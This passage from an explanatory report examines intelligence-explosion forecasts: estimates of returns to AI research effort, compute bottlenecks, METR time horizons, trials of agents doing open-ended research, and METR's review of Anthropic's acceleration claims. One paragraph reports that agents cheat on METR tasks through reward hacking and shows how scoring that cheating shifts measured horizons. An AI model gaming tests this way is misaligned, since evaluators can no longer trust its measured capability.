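All three central values are above 1, but only the range for language models rules out a loop that fades. The ranges also depend on the data being accurate, which Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to doubt. For example, language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic work more fully would probably raise r, because academic effort has grown more slowly than effort at the companies. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

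Computer chess has better records, because ratings show how strong chess programs were each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a comparison table that lists an earlier estimate of r for chess of 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but a central estimate below 1 in the field with the best data counts slightly against forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

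Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly progress could speed up:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software then takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, this takes about 17 months.

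Ho and Whitfill's conclusion that AI progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half is correct if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. But it relies on a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though they may duplicate work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent. With the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 32 months if λ is 0.7. Even the slower case would be an extraordinary acceleration.

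It matters more whether r would stay above 1 for long enough. After 8.5 doublings, software would be about 360 times better than at the start, and the historical estimates can't show how much harder ideas would be to find by then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. They also warn that past software gains may have depended on rapidly growing computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If researchers had to work with a fixed stock of computers, r could be lower than the historical data suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting those could raise r.

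### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to run themselves. The derivation so far has counted only labour as research effort. Ho and Whitfill show how much this omission matters with a second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending between 2022 and 2025. In a typical year, computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending went on computing. With those weights, research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

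That is already below 1, and it counts growth in computing as part of effort. In a software-driven explosion, only labour would grow. The Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula, accounts for this by multiplying r by labour's share of effort, here about a third. As Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, this lowers all their central estimates below 1. The figure for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. Chan and colleagues' 18-month figure depends heavily on their condition that "no other bottlenecks emerged".

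The Cobb-Douglas formula rests on a guess about how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by planning experiments better or extrapolating from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour and computing are good substitutes if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1 they are complements, and a lot of one is of limited use without the other.

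Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a different condition for each case. In the notation used here, with computing at two-thirds of research spending, they are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | r above 3 |
| σ below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

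The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies' purchases changed with prices. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more than 10% extra computing per employee, then computing and staff are good substitutes, whereas they are complements if companies hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, computing and chip rental prices, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

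Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggested that labour and computing are very good substitutes. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

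The answers differ because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, testing an idea at full scale costs twice as much. In the baseline version, companies seem to be switching from labour to cheaper computing. In the other, they spend a growing share of their budgets on frontier experiments even though the price of those experiments is rising faster than wages, which suggests they can't do without them.

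Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. They accept that this version's estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a very different ratio from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed.

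The baseline has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate completely. That shouldn't have happened if research depended only on the amount of computing. The second version is therefore hard to dismiss, whatever its faults, and the compute objection remains serious.

Even if labour and computing are complements, research could still speed up a great deal before computing holds it back. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That result fits a formula in which labour and computing start with equal weight. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, as at OpenAI, the limit falls to about 7.6 times. With σ close to zero, there would be almost no speed-up.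 A tenfold acceleration for a year could therefore happen without explosive growth in the economists' sense, but only if σ isn't far below 1.

### Experiments in place of historical data

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have squeezed most of the value out of the existing data, and that experiments would now help more. They propose several:

- **Limit the computing.** Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much software progress they make. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, computing is a weak bottleneck.
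- **Scale up small successes.** Find algorithms that work in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.
- **Separate algorithms from data.** Control which algorithms and which training data each model uses, to find out how much past progress came from better data.

If most progress has come from better data, an intelligence explosion is somewhat less likely, since good data may be hard to produce quickly. It would still be possible, because AI systems can filter data, check it and generate new problems.

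The experiments on scaling seem especially valuable because they address the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a University of Chicago team has already found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. That supports the version with frontier experiments. Chan and colleagues cite successful extrapolation from very small training runs and suggest that more research could improve it.

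These experiments are difficult because testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes enough computing for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest easier alternatives. A company could randomly vary how much AI labour its teams get, instead of moving human researchers around. Even more simply, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their guesses would be weak evidence, but they would come from people who make these trade-offs every week.

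Better data on inputs would not help if the equation itself is wrong. Economists have mostly applied it to research that grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would involve growth of thousands of percent. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to finish.

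### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming full automation. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating today if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker outcome than an explosion that compresses years into months, but in their framework an explosion can't happen without it. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

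1. How much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases, which is r again.
2. How much each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, adds to research effort.
3. How many ECI points a gain in algorithmic efficiency brings.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of two quantities is above 1. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, and the second is how fast research effort grows relative to efficiency as better AI contributes to research. One analysis sets the first at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. From the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it estimates that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points must provide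 the next tripling of research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. At that rate, 7 points don't quite double research effort, and the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out reaching that point in the near future.

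Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, was more sceptical. In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If the two measures of strength are comparable, Naam's range implies that an extra ECI point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%.

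Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports to estimate the second quantity, but they also describe a way to estimate it from budgets, which can produce that range. This method multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects the value of better systems relative to more copies of existing ones. If that share is a tenth, the estimate is 1.5% to 3% per point. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates then depends mostly on whether one trusts what engineers say about their productivity or what companies spend.

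Engineers' reports have much the same problems as the staff polls at Anthropic. Budgets reflect what managers believe is worth buying, but they can lag behind a technology changing this fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI saying that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. No company publishes what share of its research spending goes on running AI systems, so the one-tenth figure is only an illustration.

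The conclusion also depends on the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting everything from training data to later fine-tuning. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point, and a loop at 9% would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has more than tripled, as the rise in internal AI use suggests, the threshold moves back up.

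Naam's other reason for doubt is that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. He estimates that on OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models working without help succeed 80% of the time only when the tasks are about 15 minutes long. A fully autonomous loop would have to string together many tasks lasting weeks or months. This is a good argument that full automation hasn't arrived, but Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't require full automation.

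Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Some of the easily checked work where AI may help most can only be improved a little. For example, if the small programs that run calculations on chips already use half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

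*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing how much each gain in AI helps later research with how fast research gets harder. The speed of progress alone isn't enough to tell whether the loop has crossed this threshold. Companies can make rapid progress below it by spending more on people and chips, and a loop just above it can grow too slowly for anyone to notice at first. In Burtsev's model, the industry as a whole can also cross the threshold even if no single company has, because companies learn from each other's improvements. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss part of the loop.

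### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Most of these models treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the output a given amount of computing produces on those tasks.

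A software-driven explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the same computers have to cover them all, and the supply of AI labour never grows. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, r, and the lower r determines whether an explosion happens.

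Efficiency is simpler to estimate. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI systems have become more efficient, giving most weight to the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Dividing the combined rate by the growth rate of research staff gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but companies were also using more computing, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

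To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on published estimates. Both values of r were above 1 in 49% of the sets. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of the available evidence and the data come from past AI development. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the sets, so the finding that efficiency is the bottleneck is firmer than the 49% figure.

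That result depends on leaving out the computing that researchers use for experiments, an omission Tadepalli acknowledges. In this model, computing only runs the AI researchers. The omission also affects the estimate of past effort, which counts only staff. If effort includes computing as well, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, it has grown faster. That change alone lowers the r for efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.8, so the loop fades instead of barely accelerating.

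This model uses only the growth of the horizon, not its length, so Naam's evidence of short horizons in real research is less of a problem for it. A 15-minute horizon that doubles every four months works as well in the model as a 15-hour horizon that doubles at the same rate. However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's results in July were about the same as its average for the first seven months of the year. If horizons on real research tasks grow much more slowly than on METR's tests, capability could become the bottleneck after all. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose between March and October, which suggests that horizons on real research tasks are growing, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

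These studies are not fully independent of one another. Whitfill is an author of three of them and Wu of two, and Tadepalli takes the figure for OpenAI's staff growth from Ho and Whitfill. They also share a few sources on what happens inside AI companies, so an error in those sources would affect several results.

The rate of efficiency progress is the input most worth estimating more precisely. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. AI companies could narrow the range by recording how much computing each new model needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of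 research tasks.

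## Whether AI systems can do AI research: task trends and open-ended trials

Tadepalli's estimate of r for capability relies on METR's time horizons, as do many forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research. METR measures these horizons with self-contained tasks that a computer can score. AI systems do much worse on open-ended research and on the everyday work of AI companies, and it is disputed whether that gap is closing.

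### From human working time to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. The longest take many hours.
2. Skilled people attempted the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length, t.
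3. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for acting on a computer, attempted the same tasks.
4. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve relating its success rate to task length.
5. They plotted the agents' horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady exponential growth.

The curve in step 4 can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

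Here h is the 50% time horizon, since an agent has an even chance of success when t equals h. The exponent b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which implies b is about 0.6. If b were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. A low b means the agent fails at a fair number of short tasks and succeeds at a fair number of long ones.

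According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for two hours.

### The trend and month-long tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last is a later estimate:

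| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

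METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, so its current values for the older models differ somewhat. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks used. It is 196 days when the trend is measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. With the older set of tasks, the estimates from 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. Changing the tasks and the testing software therefore shortened these estimates by about a fifth, although the AI models hadn't changed.

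These differences greatly affect forecasts that extend the trend. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, about five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The table shows when AI would reach month-long tasks at each doubling time, counting from that model's release. The last column starts from the 27 minutes that METR first reported for 80% success and assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

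| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |

All six dates are extrapolated from the same model, yet the earliest and latest are more than three years apart. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, such as *AI 2027*, start from extrapolations like these and need further assumptions about how success on tasks translates into success at research.

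Short-term forecasts of the horizon are easier to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra judged that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative.

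But the test may not be able to settle her forecast. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are also too few failures to show where its success rate starts to drop. Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

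METR responded with a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

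### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A common objection to time horizons is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A language model may have memorized something that a person would spend an hour looking up, and then fail at a short task that depends on a diagram. METR's own data give this objection some support. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured difficulty well, most tasks in that range would have had mixed results.

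METR considers the time a task takes humans a good measure, on average, of its difficulty for AI models. Its post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, calls this time "strongly predictive" of whether a model will succeed. The researchers think agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, which would explain why length matters.

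In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) tested how task difficulty relates to the time humans need, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly as METR assumed elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

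This is a reason to distrust trends that include the models of 2023 and 2024, many of which had horizons within the flat stretch. But it doesn't explain away the recent growth, because the horizon doubled roughly every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both of which are above the flat stretch. That rate is based on only two noisy estimates, but it is much faster than the long-run trend.

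Measured task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's testers are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore says that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project could often finish much sooner.

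Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the sample of human testers is small and biased and the tasks are unrealistic. The tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are scored automatically, involve no colleagues or competitors, and seldom penalize a mistake. Kwa and colleagues checked whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is good evidence against the claim that the trend comes only from tidy tasks, though even the messier tasks had to be scorable by a computer.

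Gary Marcus makes a different complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He says reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart that requires only 50% success doesn't address it. METR also publishes an 80% version, but it would need many more tasks to measure 99%. How much reliability matters for an intelligence explosion depends on how easily someone can catch mistakes. If a test reveals at once whether a program works, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. If errors go unnoticed, a ten-step task whose steps each succeed 80% of the time will succeed only 11% of the time.

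How METR scores cheating can also change a horizon. Its staff look for reward hacking and change the scores where necessary. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the tasks without cheating, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard the runs where it cheated. The more often agents cheat, the more the horizon depends on this choice.

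AI companies have also competed for the highest scores on the chart, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. METR keeps most tasks private so that companies can't train on them, but companies could still train on similar ones.

### Two research projects without an automatic score

Much AI research has no score that an agent can try to raise. Researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what would count as evidence, and recognise when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of work, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. Authors from the original papers then graded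 the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables have changed in character. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for running AI models, a separate budget for experiments and six days, including a one-day extension. On a six-point scale, the persona paper scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

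The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for practical matters such as a bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The median respondent put the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance at 30%, so the rejections were less surprising.

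The agents did much worse on judgement. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later criticised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

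Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims that experiments contradicted.

Two rejections are weak evidence that agents can't produce an acceptable paper. If they could do so half the time, both attempts would still fail one time in four. The evidence is somewhat stronger because both papers scored low, with neither close to acceptance, and because a further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

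The rejections are also roughly what METR's trend predicts. If a paper takes a person three months, or about 500 working hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 would have about an 11% chance of success. The agents did not run short of time, money or engineering skill, so how they failed is better evidence than the rejections themselves.

The graders weren't neutral, since they knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Some had also co-written the evaluation. Blind review also has problems, though. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets accepted. Kirgis and colleagues released the graders' reviews and the persona agent's work, so other experts can check whether the grading was fair.

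A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, such as training speed, agents could accelerate AI a great deal without being able to write a good paper. Agents' judgement might also improve quickly if AI reviewers are reliable, because developers could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

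METR's November report found a similar weakness by a different method. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

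### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Records of the work researchers give to agents avoid the artificiality of benchmarks and trials. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses such records to argue that the charts are badly misleading. He updates his September estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon to 16 minutes and adds an estimate of about nine minutes for Google. Extending the benchmark trend using scores on the capabilities index would give figures 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Naam says the gap is widening.

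Part of Naam's case can be checked against OpenAI's own figures, by fitting METR's curve to the success rates it published. This takes the geometric midpoint of each range as the typical task length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
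| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's estimate, though partly by luck. Naam raised his estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, while the figure in the table comes from extending a curve from long tasks to much shorter ones.

The table also suggests that the argument depends heavily on which success rate is used. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is faster than METR's trend since 2019 but slower than its trend since 2024. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable enough to raise the 80% horizon much. People can cite these figures as evidence of either rapid progress or persistent unreliability.

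Some of the apparent stagnation at 80% may come from the measurement. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes that OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as agents improved. If they started delegating harder work, success rates would understate the agents' improvement.

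The size of the gap is open to question too. Naam compares the companies' records with a projection, because METR had not measured the newest models. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, METR's contractors might have needed 5 to 18 times as long for the same work. This difference could explain much of the gap, and Naam accepts that experts can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers.

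A constant gap would only delay the trend. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would close a 15-fold gap in about 16 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters much more than the gap's present size. That claim currently relies on a few months of records from one company, because Google has published data for only one period.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's researchers also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the main training run, however, had developed ideas together with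 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. This broadly fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents could carry out experiments but were poor at deciding which ones were worth doing. One researcher still felt better than AI at picking ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

### Whether people can tell how much AI helps

Even if agents can't run a project, they might greatly speed up the people who do. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey measured what staff believe about their own productivity rather than their actual productivity.

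A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 showed that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR randomly chose which of their tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools, because the tools have changed enormously since early 2025 and the developers were working on code they already knew very well. Their mistaken self-reports are more relevant today. The trial doesn't show that OpenAI's staff are wrong, but it is a good reason not to convert their answers into a rate of progress.

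METR explained in February 2026 that repeating the trial had become difficult. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers who would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than their AI agents are also unlikely to volunteer to work without AI. Some developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so a trial without them will tend to underestimate the benefit.

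Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than how productive individual researchers are. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up elevenfold from half a day. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and sets of models, and faster progress could also come from more computing power. But if agents had multiplied research output by close to eleven, the gap between the two rates would probably be much larger by now, unless computing power or human judgement was limiting progress.

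## METR's 2026 study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine some of its data, whereas OpenAI compiled its own figures on how much its agents do and how fast its models improve. METR published the study behind its twofold estimate on 5 November 2026, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

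### What Anthropic's own figures could show

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each of the company's engineers was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and that Claude models had improved at speeding up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. No outsider had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

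The company's R&D Automation Index, the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision, is closer to the automation claim. It had reached 26% by August 2026, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster the research goes. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time.

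Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate the acceleration from the eightfold rise in code. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as code written before 2025, then applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about quality is the obvious weak point, since Anthropic itself had warned about counting lines.

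Staff could also estimate their own gains, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic had taken seriously an estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, for this to be true, the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The paper calls this very unlikely.

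A survey by METR (2026) suggests one reason why such estimates tend to be high. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. People can use AI to do a lot of things that weren't worth doing before. METR's staff gave lower answers about value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered its 2025 trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

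Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material its reviewers also saw, including an internal review of the risk report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

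That last objection matters most for intelligence-explosion forecasts, because a company that watches only for full automation could miss most of the acceleration leading up to it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

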